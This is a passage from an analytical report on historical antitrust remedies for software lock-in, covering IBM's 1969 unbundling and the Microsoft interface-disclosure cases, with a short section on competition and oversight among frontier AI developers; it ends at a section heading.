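# Historical remedies for software lock-in and their lessons for frontier AI

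## What software lock-in is and how to judge a remedy

Software lock-in occurs when customers stay with a supplier because switching would cost them more than a better product is worth. An accounting firm may dislike its bookkeeping program but renew the licence every year because ten years of client records are in a format that no other program reads well. Lock-in lets the supplier charge more or improve its product less than it otherwise could, and it can shut out rivals with better software. Governments have tried to reduce it for more than half a century. Their targets have included IBM, which came to sell software separately from its computers; Microsoft, which American and European authorities required to disclose interfaces; and, more recently, the firms that control mobile phone platforms. This history is relevant to frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which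 train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability.

A remedy is what a court, regulator or settlement requires of a company to restore or protect competition. Knowing what keeps customers from switching helps in judging a remedy.

### What holds customers in place

One cause of lock-in is switching costs, which are the money, time and data a customer loses, and the retraining they need, when they change supplier. Someone who leaves a familiar spreadsheet program must relearn commands, rebuild templates and check that old files still open. In general, switching costs arise when a customer has made an investment specific to the current seller and would have to make it again with any new one (Klemperer 2005, *Network Effects and Switching Costs*).

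The other cause is the network effect, by which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or build for it. A messaging app, however good, is useless to someone whose friends all use a different one. With an operating system the effect is indirect, because more users attract more programmers, whose programs make the system more valuable to its users.

An operating system is also the standard example of a platform, a product on which other firms build their own products. A complementor is a firm whose product runs on or works with another firm's platform, such as a studio that writes games for a phone's operating system. The platform and the products, firms and users that depend on it form an ecosystem. A platform owner needs complementors because they supply much of the network effect, but it may also see them as a threat. For example, a web browser that runs the same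 programs on every operating system makes the choice of operating system matter less.

Lock-in does not always hurt customers. Firms that expect to profit from captive buyers later compete to win them early, with introductory offers and prices below cost, and in the simplest economic models the early discount exactly offsets the later overcharge. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a long survey of the research, call this competition "for the market". They think it usually works less well than those models suggest, because sellers stop competing for one another's customers, entrants start without a base of users, and buyers expect last year's winner to win again. These conditions help dominant firms most, so Farrell and Klemperer suspect that firms choose incompatibility too often, and they favour policies that encourage compatibility. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis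 dispute both the textbook case of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, and the importance of network effects in general. Klemperer thought their general scepticism was probably a minority view.

### When a user moves

A user moves only if the rival's quality, minus its price, plus its network value, exceeds the same sum for the incumbent by more than the switching cost. With r for the rival and i for the incumbent:

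(Qr − Pr + Nr) − (Qi − Pi + Ni) > S

Q is what the product would be worth to the user if nobody else had it, P is its price, N is the value that other people's use adds, and S is the switching cost.

The figures in this example are invented. An office worker uses an established word processor that costs $300 and is worth $500 to her over three years. She gains another $200 from swapping documents with colleagues who use it too, so her net benefit is $400. A rival program costs $200 and is worth $600 to her, but few colleagues have it, so its network value is only $50 and its net benefit is $450. Switching would gain her $50, but finding and installing the rival, converting old files and relearning commands would cost her $150, so she stays.

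Her colleagues are in the same position. If they all moved together, the rival's network value would rise to $200, and each of them would have a total of $600, or $450 after paying the switching cost, compared with $400 today. Everyone would be $50 better off, but nobody has a reason to go first. Farrell and Klemperer use the term "collective switching costs" for such cases.

Remedies differ in which of these terms they change.

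| Remedy | What the company must do | What changes | Effect on the office worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up | Split into separate companies | No term directly; the new companies set their own prices and decide which products work together | Hard to predict |
| Unbundling | Price and sell separately what it sold as one package | Pi, which a departing customer now saves | If the $300 sat inside the price of her computer, the rival would trail by $250; separate pricing gives it a $50 lead, and she stays |
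| Interface disclosure | Publish the rules by which other programs use its own | Nr | The rival can handle her colleagues' files; its network value rises to $180 and its lead to $180, and she moves |
| Portability | Let users take their data, settings or applications to another supplier | S | S falls to $40, and she moves |
| Changed defaults | Stop presetting its own product, or show a choice screen (a menu that asks the user to pick) | The part of S that goes on finding and installing an alternative | S falls to $95, and she stays |
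| Compulsory access | Admit rivals or complementors to its platform on regulated terms | Whether the rival is available at all, and often Pr | If $60 of the rival's price was a commission to the incumbent, ending it lifts the lead to $110, and she stays |
| Inspection | Let independent experts check its conduct | No term | She stays |

Several remedies would not get this customer to switch, because she has years of files. A new employee has nothing to convert or relearn. She only has to find and install a program that did not come with the computer. If avoiding that effort is worth, say, $60 to her and the rival is worth only $50 more than the preset product, she stays with the preset. A choice screen cuts the effort to perhaps $5, so she picks the rival. Klemperer's survey reaches a similar conclusion: switching costs make it hard for an entrant to win other firms' customers, but an incumbent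 that charges its captive customers high prices leaves room for an entrant that sells only to newcomers. So where most people already own the product, even a well-designed remedy may shift market share slowly.

Market share can also mislead because a remedy can lower prices without causing anyone to switch. Suppose portability has cut the switching cost to $40 and a rival's offer is better by $50. If the incumbent lowers its price by $15, the rival's advantage falls to $35, so customers stay and pay less. Something like this seems to have happened with mobile phones in the United States after regulators made carriers let departing customers keep their numbers. Studies cited in *Antitrust Interoperability Remedies* (Hovenkamp 2023) found lower prices and no rush to a single dominant carrier. Large carriers such as Verizon had fought the rule, which suggests they expected it to hurt them.

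### Splitting a company or connecting it

Herbert Hovenkamp, a legal scholar, argues that interoperability, the ability of products from different firms to work together, is often a better remedy than a break-up. A court can order a break-up without supervising the firm afterwards, but splitting a firm can do harm where size itself makes the product cheaper or better. Hovenkamp imagines a firm whose unit cost falls to $1 only when it makes 100 units, in a market where buyers would want about 90 at that price. As a monopoly, it might sell 70 units at $1.60. If a court cut it in half, each half would have much higher costs, and the competitive price could exceed the old monopoly price. The split also wouldn't last, since one half would eventually outgrow the other or merge with it. Network effects cause the same difficulty, because two telephone networks whose customers cannot call each other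 are worth less than a single network.

AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, was subject to both remedies. A 1982 consent decree (a settlement enforceable as a court order) split off seven regional companies and required them to connect with one another and with newcomers. Many of the regional companies later merged, and one bought AT&T. The duty to connect survived, and Congress wrote it into law in 1996. Hovenkamp considers this duty much more successful than the split. He doubts that the split added much competition even at the time, because companies serving different regions rarely compete.

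For products that differ as much as social networks do, he prefers "static" interoperability, which amounts to portability, to the "dynamic" kind, a live exchange of data between services. Dynamic interoperability would be technically awkward there and could send everyone to the largest network, though he grants that portability may also let users carry their data toward the dominant firm. His firmest condition for compulsory sharing is that the particular product must be dominant. Google handled over 92% of searches in 2022 and Microsoft's Bing about 3%, so a rule that might make sense for Google would not make sense for Bing, even though Microsoft is an enormous company. Where no product dominates, he expects compulsory sharing to produce lookalike products and free riding.

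An American court can impose a remedy only after it finds an antitrust violation or the parties settle, but a legislature can act without such a finding, as the European Union did with its Digital Markets Act. An order to interoperate also needs years of supervision, so a court may appoint a technical monitor, a group of independent experts with access to the company's staff, documents or code, to check that it obeys.

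### Competition and invention

A remedy that lowers prices today could still do harm if it slowed later invention, and economists have long disagreed about how likely that is. Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared what a cost-cutting invention is worth to a monopolist and to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. If the saving is large enough, the inventor can collect the full monopoly profit on the new method. The monopolist collects the same profit but gives up the profit it was already earning. Suppose the new method yields a profit of $12 million and the monopolist already earns $10 million. The inventor then gains $12 million and the monopolist only $2 million. The difference is smaller for smaller inventions, but the inventor still gains more. Joseph Schumpeter had argued in 1942 that progress came from "the doors of the large concerns",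 which had the means to do research, and that temporary market power was the reward that paid for it. Arrow conceded that a monopolist may keep more of an invention's value, but thought that its existing profits weighed against this.

Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, thinks the two positions fit together. A firm has an incentive to invent when it can win profitable sales by offering something better and can stop others from copying it too fast. High switching costs weaken this incentive because even an excellent product wins few customers. A remedy that cuts switching costs but leaves inventions with their inventors should therefore encourage progress, while forcing a company to hand over its newest technology could discourage it. Shapiro adds that firms often invent by combining complementary assets, which is a reason for caution about break-ups.

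### What would have happened anyway

For each case, we ask whether the company's dominance fell, whether technical progress sped up or slowed down, and whether the remedy caused either change.

The last is the hardest, because it depends on what would have happened without the remedy. The appeal judges in the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001) faced a version of this problem. Microsoft argued that the government had to prove that Netscape's browser and the Java programming language would have challenged Windows without the company's restrictions. The judges replied that nobody could "confidently reconstruct a product's hypothetical technological development" (quoted in Constantine Cannon, 2009, a law firm's publication). They let the government infer the harm and made Microsoft bear the uncertainty, since its own conduct had created it. That approach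 can decide a lawsuit, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a remedy worked, because the uncertainty remains and there is no wrongdoer to bear it.

Remedies are harder to judge in software than in, say, cement, because new technology keeps arriving while the remedy is in force. When Judge Amit Mehta refused to break up Google in September 2025, he wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case" (Bloomberg Law, *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat*, 2025). He also complained that the court had "to gaze into a crystal ball" (PBS, *Judge orders search shakeup in Google monopoly case*). If Google's share of search now falls, chatbots and the court's order will both be possible causes.

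Switching costs may also be falling without any legal order. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that AI agents can translate between data formats and operate websites built for people, so a company gains little by keeping its interfaces closed. On WebArena, a test of web tasks, the best score rose from about 9% in March 2023 to about 72% in January 2026, against 78% for humans. If agents did make switching easier, a portability rule introduced in those years would look more effective than it was.

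Network effects add a subtler problem. Early events, including accidents, can decide which product everyone ends up using, so a small push at the right moment may matter more than a large one later. There is also only one Microsoft and only one Google, which leaves no untreated twin for comparison. The best available substitutes are comparisons across countries, where one had the remedy and another did not, and close attention to dates. A change that began before the order, or that arrived equally in places the order did not reach, probably had another cause. (Companies do sometimes change their conduct because they see an order coming, so even the dates can deceive.)

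### Competition and oversight

Judging a remedy for frontier AI also means asking how it affects oversight, which the older antitrust cases seldom considered. Oversight is the ability of governments, independent evaluators and the public to learn what a developer is doing, test its systems and make it change course. Competition lets customers switch to another developer, but it does not by itself let anyone examine a developer's training data, safety tests or unreleased models. Much of the risk also falls on people who are not the developer's customers.

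AI models can compete closely without being transparent. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, gives March 2026 scores from the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between answers from competing models. Anthropic scored 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481, a spread of 22 points, compared with about 97 for the top four a year earlier. The same report places the most capable models among the least transparent.

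*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 competing developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before. Part of the drop may come from changes to many of the indicators, but some companies did stop publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, one of the better scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. On many topics, Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure. xAI scored 14 and was second on the Arena leaderboard a few months later.

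Competition may still improve disclosure. The three highest scorers, led by IBM with 95, all sell mainly to businesses, and business buyers may well ask more questions than the public does. But an index like this mostly measures what companies choose to publish, which is only the first part of oversight. Testing requires access to the models, which only some of the 13 companies give outside evaluators before release.

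## Selling software separately from computers at IBM

Until 1969, companies that rented an IBM computer got software, training and help from IBM's engineers at no extra charge. That June, IBM announced separate prices for many of these things, which is now the standard example of unbundling. IBM acted without a court order, at a time when it expected an antitrust suit. Economists and historians still disagree about how much the threat of a suit influenced the decision, and how much the decision contributed to the software industry that followed.

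### What came with the computer

According to *The U.S. Software Industry* (Steinmueller, 1995), IBM accounted for between two thirds and three quarters of mainframe sales and leases in the 1960s. Companies and government agencies used these large computers for payrolls, accounts and reservations. Most customers preferred to lease. System/360, the family of compatible machines that IBM announced in 1964, rented for between $8,800 and $60,000 a month, depending on the model. The rent covered the hardware, the operating system, a catalogue of ready-made programs, training courses and the work of IBM's systems engineers, who often wrote programs with the customer.

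Much of the catalogue grew out of that joint work, according to Hugh Williams and Burton Grad, two IBM staff members who served on the task force that planned the unbundling (*Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad*, Computer History Museum, 1985). Before the unbundling, IBM also distributed programs that customers had written, as is and at no charge. Quality varied. Grad remembered a joke that on the smaller machines it hardly mattered whether a program worked, as long as the catalogue showed that a computer could do that kind of job.

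An independent firm with a program to sell therefore had to ask customers to pay twice, since they had already paid for IBM's version in the rent and got nothing back if they didn't use it. Informatics, a programming contractor founded in 1962, tried anyway with Mark IV, a program for managing large files. *Development and Structure of the International Software Industry, 1950-1990* (Campbell-Kelly, 1995) reports that Mark IV's $30,000 price "astounded" users when it went on sale in 1967. By late 1968 the program had 44 customers.

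Steinmueller cites an estimate that in 1969 about 2,800 American firms earned $600 million from writing programs under contract but only $20 million to $25 million from software products. Computer users spent far more, billions of dollars, on writing their own programs. Bundling was only one reason that products sold so poorly. Another was that, before System/360, different IBM models needed different software, so few customers could have used any one program even if it had been cheap.

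### From punched cards to software

The government had challenged IBM's packaging before. IBM required customers who leased its punched-card machines to buy their cards from IBM too, and the Supreme Court held this illegal in 1936. The Justice Department sued again in 1952, and IBM settled in January 1956 by signing a consent decree. *Memes and Myths of Antitrust* (Langlois, 2024) lists the main terms. IBM had to give up long leases and offer its machines for sale on terms comparable to the rent. It had to license its patents at reasonable rates, and to sell competitors enough card presses to bring its own share of card production below half within seven years. It also had to run its service bureau, which processed customers' data for a fee, as a separate company.

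The sale provision created a new business of buying IBM machines and leasing them to others. The patent provision probably achieved less because, as Langlois points out, IBM could keep an invention to itself by using it only inside its own products. Thomas Watson Jr., who became chief executive that year, saw the decree as a victory because he expected electronic computers to replace the card machines anyway.

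In the late 1960s the Justice Department was investigating IBM again, and IBM's bundle now included software. American courts then treated tying, the sale of one product on condition that the customer takes another, as illegal in itself. Burke Marshall, IBM's general counsel, told Watson that the company would lose if it had to defend the practice. Grad had heard a slightly different version, in which the lawyers worried most about the free systems engineering. Once IBM had decided to charge for that, he said, it had to charge for training too. He was speaking at the Computer History Museum's *ADAPSO Reunion Workshop* (2002), a discussion among veterans of IBM and of the software trade association ADAPSO.

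On December 6, 1968, IBM announced that it would change its practices. Five days later Control Data, a maker of very fast scientific computers, sued IBM over its conduct in the hardware market. The Justice Department sued on January 17, 1969, the last business day of the Johnson administration. It alleged that IBM had monopolised general-purpose computers, partly by selling hardware, software and support for a single price. It also accused IBM of announcing products long before they were ready and of building "fighting machines", computers designed to hurt a rival rather than to earn a profit. The government asked the court to order separate pricing and reserved the right to ask for a break-up.

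Applied Data Research, a small software firm, sued IBM in April. Its co-founder Martin Goetz said that the firm had competed with IBM's free programs for about four years, and sued only when IBM announced that its operating system would include TSO, a new program for sharing one computer among many users.

### What IBM charged for and what stayed free

IBM published the details on June 23, 1969. The new terms applied to new orders immediately, and existing customers had until January 1, 1970.

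| Part of the old package | After the announcement |
|---|---|
| Most work by systems engineers | Separate charge |
| Customer training courses | Separate charge |
| Seventeen programs, including CICS (which let many terminals use an application at once) and IMS (a database system) | Monthly licence fee |
| Most later application programs | Monthly licence fee |
| Operating systems, including TSO | Free with the computer |
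| An assembler, the basic tool for writing programs | Free with the computer |
| Programs that a customer already had | Free |

Williams explained that software stayed free if the hardware could not run without it. IBM kept the assembler free because programmers needed it to maintain everything else. The lawyers compared the operating system to a car's tyres or its petrol, which Williams thought showed mainly that they did not understand programming. Grad said the task force had no underlying theory to defend this division between free and paid software and didn't expect it to last five years. It lasted until the late 1970s because nobody took IBM to court over it.

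Accounts differ on whether new customers had to pay for IBM's older programs. Steinmueller writes that IBM kept supplying them free to both new and existing customers, and History of Information's *Unbundling at IBM Gives Rise to the Software and Services Industry* also describes the charge as applying to future programs. Grad recalled that existing customers kept the programs they had and new ones had to pay.

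In return for the new charges, IBM cut its hardware prices by 3%. At the System/360 rents given above, this saved a customer between $264 and $1,800 a month. IBM (1970) listed one program at $175 a month, which alone would have used up two thirds of the saving on the cheapest model. Customers protested loudly. The size of the cut also matters for judging the remedy, because unbundling works by letting customers save money when they get software elsewhere. They could do so only on the programs that now had a price, since they were still paying for the rest in the rent.

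"Unbundle of Joy", a September 1969 article in *Barron's*, argued that IBM had turned legal pressure into several new markets that it could easily dominate. Williams later said he wished that had been true.

### The software business after 1969

Independent software firms grew quickly in the 1970s. Campbell-Kelly estimates that the revenue of all American software firms rose from under $0.5 billion in 1970, about 3.7% of the computer business, to about $2 billion in 1979, or roughly 17% a year before adjusting for inflation. These figures are rough. Another estimate in the same article gives $650 million for contract programming and $70 million for packaged software in 1970, which together exceed $0.5 billion. Steinmueller gives $2.5 billion for 1970, but that includes services such as data processing.

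Packaged software, the part of the industry that unbundling should have affected most, grew fastest. By Campbell-Kelly's figures, its annual sales rose from $70 million in 1970 to about $1 billion by 1975. Life insurance companies alone could choose from 275 packages offered by 81 vendors by 1972, where before they had mostly made do with IBM's free programs. Mark IV installations rose from 44 in late 1968 to 170 in spring 1969, 300 in 1970 and 600 in 1973.

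Mark IV's sales first jumped before IBM had published any prices. Customers may have been reacting to IBM's December announcement that free software was ending, or sales of a good product may have been about to rise anyway.

Database systems were the independents' best market because IBM's offerings were weak. Cullinane, Cincom and Software AG all built large businesses there. IBM did not do well in applications either. Grad, who ran some of that work, called IBM's insurance packages "nothing" compared with CICS and IMS. The abstract of a later oral history with him (Computer History Museum, 2013) refers to IBM's failure to produce any successful application for large customers.

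Some existing contractors also did poorly. System Development Corporation, which had written the software for the American air defence system, tried to sell its newspaper typesetting program as a package. It sold about fifteen copies, most of which needed expensive tailoring that the price did not cover.

IBM still sold more software than anyone else, with 31.9% of the world market in 1992 against 8.3% for Microsoft. It already had a huge base of users, and it could afford to lease a program for a few hundred dollars a month, while smaller firms needed the full price at once. But it lost control over which programs its customers could reasonably choose.

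### Would IBM have done it anyway?

Fisher, McKie and Mancke, who consulted for IBM's antitrust defence, wrote in 1983 that no evidence in the trial record connected the unbundling with the government's investigation. They attributed the decision to the rising cost of software, which grew from about a twentieth of IBM's research and development spending in 1960 to about a third in 1969.

The people who did the work remembered it differently. Williams said that IBM acted mainly to avoid a Justice Department suit and that "there was no positive motivation". He thought the company would have waited another five years if it had had the choice. Grad agreed that there was no market to go after. Watson's 1990 memoir also gives the legal advice as the reason. All these accounts were given after the events, and Williams misremembered at least one point. He described the unbundling as a response to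 Control Data's suit, which came five days after the announcement, although Control Data had been collecting evidence for two years and IBM may well have expected the suit. Even so, none of these witnesses had an obvious reason to exaggerate the lawyers' role, whereas consultants to the defence clearly had a reason to play it down.

A better argument for the commercial explanation comes from Langlois, who thinks unbundling was already being planned because of System/360's effect on IBM's business. Once the models shared a common design, other companies could make disk drives and other equipment that plugged into them. Customers who bought that equipment still used IBM's software, but IBM had no good way to charge them for it. Langlois quotes the memoir of Watts Humphrey, a senior IBM engineer involved in the decision, who wrote that the 1956 decree was the "initial trigger" but that management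 also wanted to unbundle for competitive reasons.

Several other mainframe makers kept their software bundled for a few years after 1969, hoping to win customers from IBM, but by the mid-1970s separate pricing was normal throughout the industry. Bundling therefore still had commercial advantages in 1969, but they were fading. This fits Williams's offhand guess of five years fairly well. IBM would probably have sold software separately even without the lawsuits, which seem to have determined the timing.

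Campbell-Kelly thinks that a packaged-software industry would have developed eventually without IBM's decision, and that unbundling sped it up by leading people to see software as something with a price rather than a free good. Computers had become about a hundred times more powerful during the 1960s, while programmers had become only two or three times more productive, so fewer customers could afford to write all their own software. System/360 had also given software firms their first large group of customers who could all run the same program, and cheap minicomputers were bringing in new users.

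IBM licensed its priced programs worldwide from the first day, according to Williams, because it could not sell a program in one country and give it away in another. Yet American firms came to dominate the new industry, which suggests that separate pricing worked best where there were already many programmers and contractors ready to take advantage of it.

Unbundling also had a drawback for programmers. IBM had encouraged the free exchange of code as long as software helped sell machines. After 1969 it moved to licensing its software and strongly protecting its intellectual property.

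### The lawsuit and the personal computer

The government's case continued for more than twelve years after IBM gave up bundling, the first practice listed in the complaint. Control Data had been helping the government with a large database of evidence, but it settled with IBM in 1973. It received IBM's service bureau, among other things, and handed over the database, which IBM promptly destroyed. The trial began in 1975, and IBM called 856 witnesses. On January 8, 1982, William Baxter, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, dropped the case as "without merit", so the court never ruled on it.

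Wu (2020), in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, argues that the case succeeded anyway, because a dominant company behaves differently while a government is suing to break it up, even if no court ever orders a breakup. Tim Wu, a legal scholar who later advised President Biden on competition policy, borrows a phrase in his title that Langlois traces to Thurman Arnold, the antitrust chief under Franklin Roosevelt.

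Wu has good evidence that the suit changed how people worked inside IBM. Lawyers decided what people could say at meetings, and developers could not buy a competitor's machine to look at it. He believes this caution shaped the IBM PC, which came out in August 1981. IBM bought the processor from Intel and licensed the operating system from Microsoft, then a small company, without asking for exclusive rights. Microsoft could therefore sell the same system to Compaq and other makers of compatible computers, which within a few years had taken most of the market IBM had created. IBM also turned down chances to buy the operating system outright in 1980 and 10% of Microsoft in 1986. Joseph Porac, who studied the deal, gave "antitrust phobia" as one of the main reasons for the non-exclusive licence.

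The critics have other explanations for most of this. In a 1994 interview quoted in Stapp's *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020), Bill Gates said that Microsoft had insisted on keeping the right to license other manufacturers and accepted a low fixed fee in exchange. Gates had some reason to credit his own bargaining, but the trade makes sense for both sides. Langlois adds that almost nobody at IBM thought the PC could threaten the mainframe, so the company saw no harm in leaving the operating system to someone else. IBM also wanted to build the PC quickly, which Wu accepts was the main reason it used other firms' parts.

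Two other IBM decisions also fit badly with a fear of seeming too powerful. Wu himself mentions that IBM offered to buy CP/M, a competing operating system, outright. In late 1982 it also bought 12% of Intel for $250 million. The case had ended by then, but IBM's refusal of the smaller stake in Microsoft, in 1986, came after the case too.

*Antitrust in High-Tech Industries* (Crandall and Jackson, 2011) attributes the outcome to the microprocessor. It argues that Apple was selling small computers years before IBM, and that rapidly falling chip prices would have undermined the mainframe whatever the Justice Department did. Crandall and Jackson note that IBM's share price rose by 60% between January 1969 and January 1981, compared with 17% for the S&P 500, and began to lag only after the suit had ended. The share price is weaker evidence than it looks, because the harm from the decisions Wu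 has in mind would only have shown up later. Wu more fairly criticizes the paper for listing separate pricing among the government's aims without mentioning that IBM had adopted it.

Still, unbundling seems to have had little direct connection with the PC. Wu argues that it set the pattern of separately priced programs that Microsoft and others followed, but Campbell-Kelly describes the new PC software firms as almost totally disconnected from the older industry. VisiCalc, the spreadsheet that persuaded many businesses to buy an Apple II, was the part-time work of two people and reportedly cost $500 to launch. In 1985 Grad called any influence on the PC "pretty remotely indirect", though Wu quotes him as writing in 2002 that unbundling had provided a framework for microcomputer software.

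The government's lawsuit may have softened IBM's terms with small suppliers like Microsoft, but it appears to have deterred the company less where IBM saw a threat to its main business. In 1970 and 1971, with the suit pending, IBM cut the prices of disk and tape drives to fight the makers of compatible equipment, by 30% for one repackaged disk unit. It then offered discounts of 8% on one-year leases and 16% on two-year leases while raising other prices, according to *IBM fighting the Plug-Compatible Manufacturers*, a page on a personal history site.

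The suit's effect on technical progress is harder to judge. If Wu is right, it left room for other people's inventions. Crandall and Jackson doubt that making a large, inventive company less ambitious is a benefit. The government's original 1969 complaint also asked the court to stop IBM from selling hardware likely to earn less than its other machines, and Crandall and Jackson think such a rule could have kept IBM out of personal computers.

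### Where IBM's hold lasted

IBM never regained its old position in applications and databases, but it kept control of the mainframe's core software. It began to charge for operating systems in the late 1970s, and no serious competitor appeared. In 1985, Williams and Grad both described this part of the market as closed. Goetz said that IBM had started charging mainly because Amdahl and the Japanese manufacturers were building compatible computers and using IBM's free operating system on them. Here separate pricing protected IBM, because buyers of rival machines now had to pay IBM for the operating system.

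Price was a small part of why mainframe customers stayed with IBM. IBM had spent some 5,000 staff-years on the operating system for System/360, and any substitute would have had to run every program that customers had written for it. CICS also kept most of its market, even though IBM charged for it from the start. Williams attributed much of this to the timing of the sale, because IBM's salesmen included CICS, a database and a language in the standard proposal for a new computer, and independent firms could get the customer's attention only afterwards. Many customers still bought the items together, although they were priced separately.

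Lee Keet's firm sold Task/Master, a competitor to CICS. He said Task/Master had more than 20% of the market in 1978, when IBM tied CICS to its database system for smaller computers. By his account, the IBM staff he complained to agreed that it was a tie and told him he could sue, but he decided not to. IBM tied the products nine years into the government's case, which counts against Wu's claim that the pending suit kept IBM from bundling again. In the early 1980s, IBM combined fourteen products, including an operating system, into one package for small customers. After complaints, it agreed to leave out products a customer did not want and reduce the charge.

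The longest dispute was about interfaces. A firm that sold a database for IBM computers had to know how the next version of the operating system would behave, and IBM's own programmers could find out earlier. In 1973 ADAPSO asked IBM to give interface specifications to outside firms at the same time as to its own hardware organisation, and it was still making much the same demands in 1987. Grad remembered that IBM adopted such a rule internally, but Keet remembered only that the company had said it was considering one. During the 1980s IBM also stopped supplying source code, the readable form of a program, with its products. One argument it gave was that it did not want software companies "grazing" through the code for gaps they could fill.

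The European Commission went further than the American government had. In 1980 it accused IBM of abusing a dominant position in System/370, the successor to System/360, partly by giving competitors interface information too late. In August 1984 it suspended the case in return for IBM's undertaking to disclose, in good time, enough interface information for competitors in the European Community to attach their own hardware and software to System/370. IBM had to disclose hardware interfaces within four months of announcing a product, or when the product became generally available if that was sooner. It also agreed to sell its processors there without including main memory in the price, except for the small amount needed for testing. IBM paid no fine and admitted no abuse.

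The undertaking dealt with a barrier that separate pricing had not addressed. A competitor's disk drive or database is useless at any price if it doesn't work with the customer's computer. The undertaking committed IBM to helping others attach products to its mainframes, but it did not make the mainframe itself easier to leave, because customers still had years of their own programs written for IBM's operating systems. IBM's position in computing as a whole weakened in the late 1980s and the 1990s, largely because networks of personal computers and small servers had taken over work that mainframes used to do. IBM remained dominant among the customers who stayed with mainframes.

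## Disclosing interfaces in the Microsoft cases

In a 1984 undertaking to the European Commission, IBM agreed to tell competitors how to attach their products to its mainframes. By 2004 Microsoft was under two similar binding orders, one American and one European. The American order covered the way Windows personal computers communicate with servers, the central machines that store files and run programs for a network. Few firms took up what it offered. The European order gave Microsoft's rivals more, but only after three more years and heavy fines. Yet software firms in Microsoft's strongest markets seem to have become more inventive soon after it settled the American case, which is hard to explain if the disclosures did so little.

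### The applications barrier to entry

An operating system does routine work for the programs that run on it. When a word processor prints a page, for example, it makes a request through an application programming interface, or API, and the operating system sends the printer detailed instructions. A program that relies on one operating system's APIs needs a good deal of rewriting to run on another.

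In the suit that the United States and nineteen states brought in May 1998, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found that Microsoft had more than 90% of the market for PC operating systems, and that some 70,000 programs ran only on Windows. The indirect network effect tended to preserve this lead, creating an obstacle for rivals that Jackson called the "applications barrier to entry". A rival could offer a faster and cheaper system and still lose, because its customers would have almost no programs to run on it.

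Two middleware products offered a way around the barrier. Middleware is software that sits between the operating system and other programs and has its own APIs. Netscape's Navigator, a web browser released in late 1994, ran on several operating systems and had about 80% of browser use by 1995. Java, from the computer maker Sun Microsystems, let programmers write a program once and run it on any machine that had a supporting program called a Java runtime, which Netscape distributed with Navigator from 1996. If developers came to write for Java or Navigator instead of Windows, the maker of a new operating system would only have to supply a runtime or a browser, rather than attract thousands of developers. Netscape's chief technical officer boasted that the two products would reduce Windows to "slightly buggy device drivers", the minor software that operates hardware such as printers.

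In the mid-1990s this was still a distant prospect. Evans, Nichols and Schmalensee point out in *U.S. v. Microsoft* (2005) that Navigator had few APIs at the time and no robust programming language. All three consulted for Microsoft on the case, Schmalensee testified at the trial, and Microsoft supported their research. But Jackson agreed with them on the main point, finding insufficient evidence that either product would already have brought real competition to Windows if Microsoft had not interfered.

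### From the break-up order to the 2002 judgments

Jackson did find that Microsoft had set out to crush both products. It restricted PC makers' freedom to remove its browser, Internet Explorer, and signed exclusive contracts with internet providers and software firms. It threatened to stop making Office for Apple's computers unless Apple favoured Internet Explorer. It also gave developers Java tools that led them to unknowingly write programs that ran only on Windows. In June 2000 Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into an operating systems company and an applications company.

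A year later the D.C. Circuit appeals court unanimously upheld the central finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. It reversed the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise browsers, and returned to the lower court the claim that it had illegally tied Internet Explorer to Windows, which the government then dropped. It also reversed the break-up, because Jackson had ordered it without a hearing on the remedy. More important for what followed, the court held that a monopolist does not break the law "simply by developing a product that is incompatible with those of its rivals". American law therefore gave Microsoft no general duty to help other companies' products work with Windows.

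The case went to a new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who told the parties to negotiate. The United States and nine states settled in November 2001. The remaining states held out for tougher terms, but in November 2002 she entered nearly the same judgment in both cases.

PC makers gained the right to hide the icons and menus that led to Microsoft's middleware, and to install and promote rival products. Microsoft could not retaliate against them for doing so, and with limited exceptions it had to license Windows to all of them at the same royalty. It could no longer pay firms to use its platform software exclusively. It also had to publish the APIs that its own middleware used to work with Windows, which added about 290 APIs to the thousands already public.

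Most of these terms addressed things Microsoft had done. But the government had conceded in April 2000 that neither Navigator nor Java still had a prospect of lowering the applications barrier, so a ban on the old conduct would mainly have protected products that had already lost. The government wanted a remedy that would also protect the next threat to Windows, which it thought might come from servers.

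### What a protocol does

When an office PC starts up, it checks for a network and sends a message to a server. If the server recognises the message, the two machines open a session. They then exchange messages whenever the user saves a file to a shared drive or prints on a network printer. The agreed rules for the form and order of these messages are called communications protocols.

Many protocols are public standards, but Microsoft had added its own extensions to some of them. One was Kerberos, an open standard for checking users' identities on a network. Microsoft extended it so that the message identifying a user to a server also carried the user's permissions. A non-Windows machine could still prove its user's identity to a Microsoft server, but it could not use all of the permission service.

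Section III.E of the judgments addressed this kind of difference by requiring Microsoft to make available, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, every protocol that Windows on a PC used to communicate "natively" with a Microsoft server, meaning without added software. The hope was that server programs could grow into a platform, as Navigator might have done. Microsoft could prevent this if Windows PCs worked properly only with its own servers.

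Page and Childers (2007), in *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy*, trace the idea for section III.E to failed settlement talks in early 2000, after the trial record had closed, when the Justice Department was asking Microsoft's competitors what worried them. The trial had hardly dealt with servers. Judge Kollar-Kotelly accepted that the section went beyond the conduct the courts had found illegal, but she thought the judgments might soon be obsolete without it because computing was moving to networks.

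She also kept the disclosure requirement narrow. The states that had not settled wanted Microsoft to disclose nearly every interface between its products, without royalties. She thought that such broad disclosure would let rivals clone Windows and that free licences would be "unduly confiscatory". She left out the protocols between Microsoft's Outlook email program and its Exchange mail server, because Outlook is an addition to Windows. Microsoft could also withhold information to protect security features.

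### Licensing the protocols

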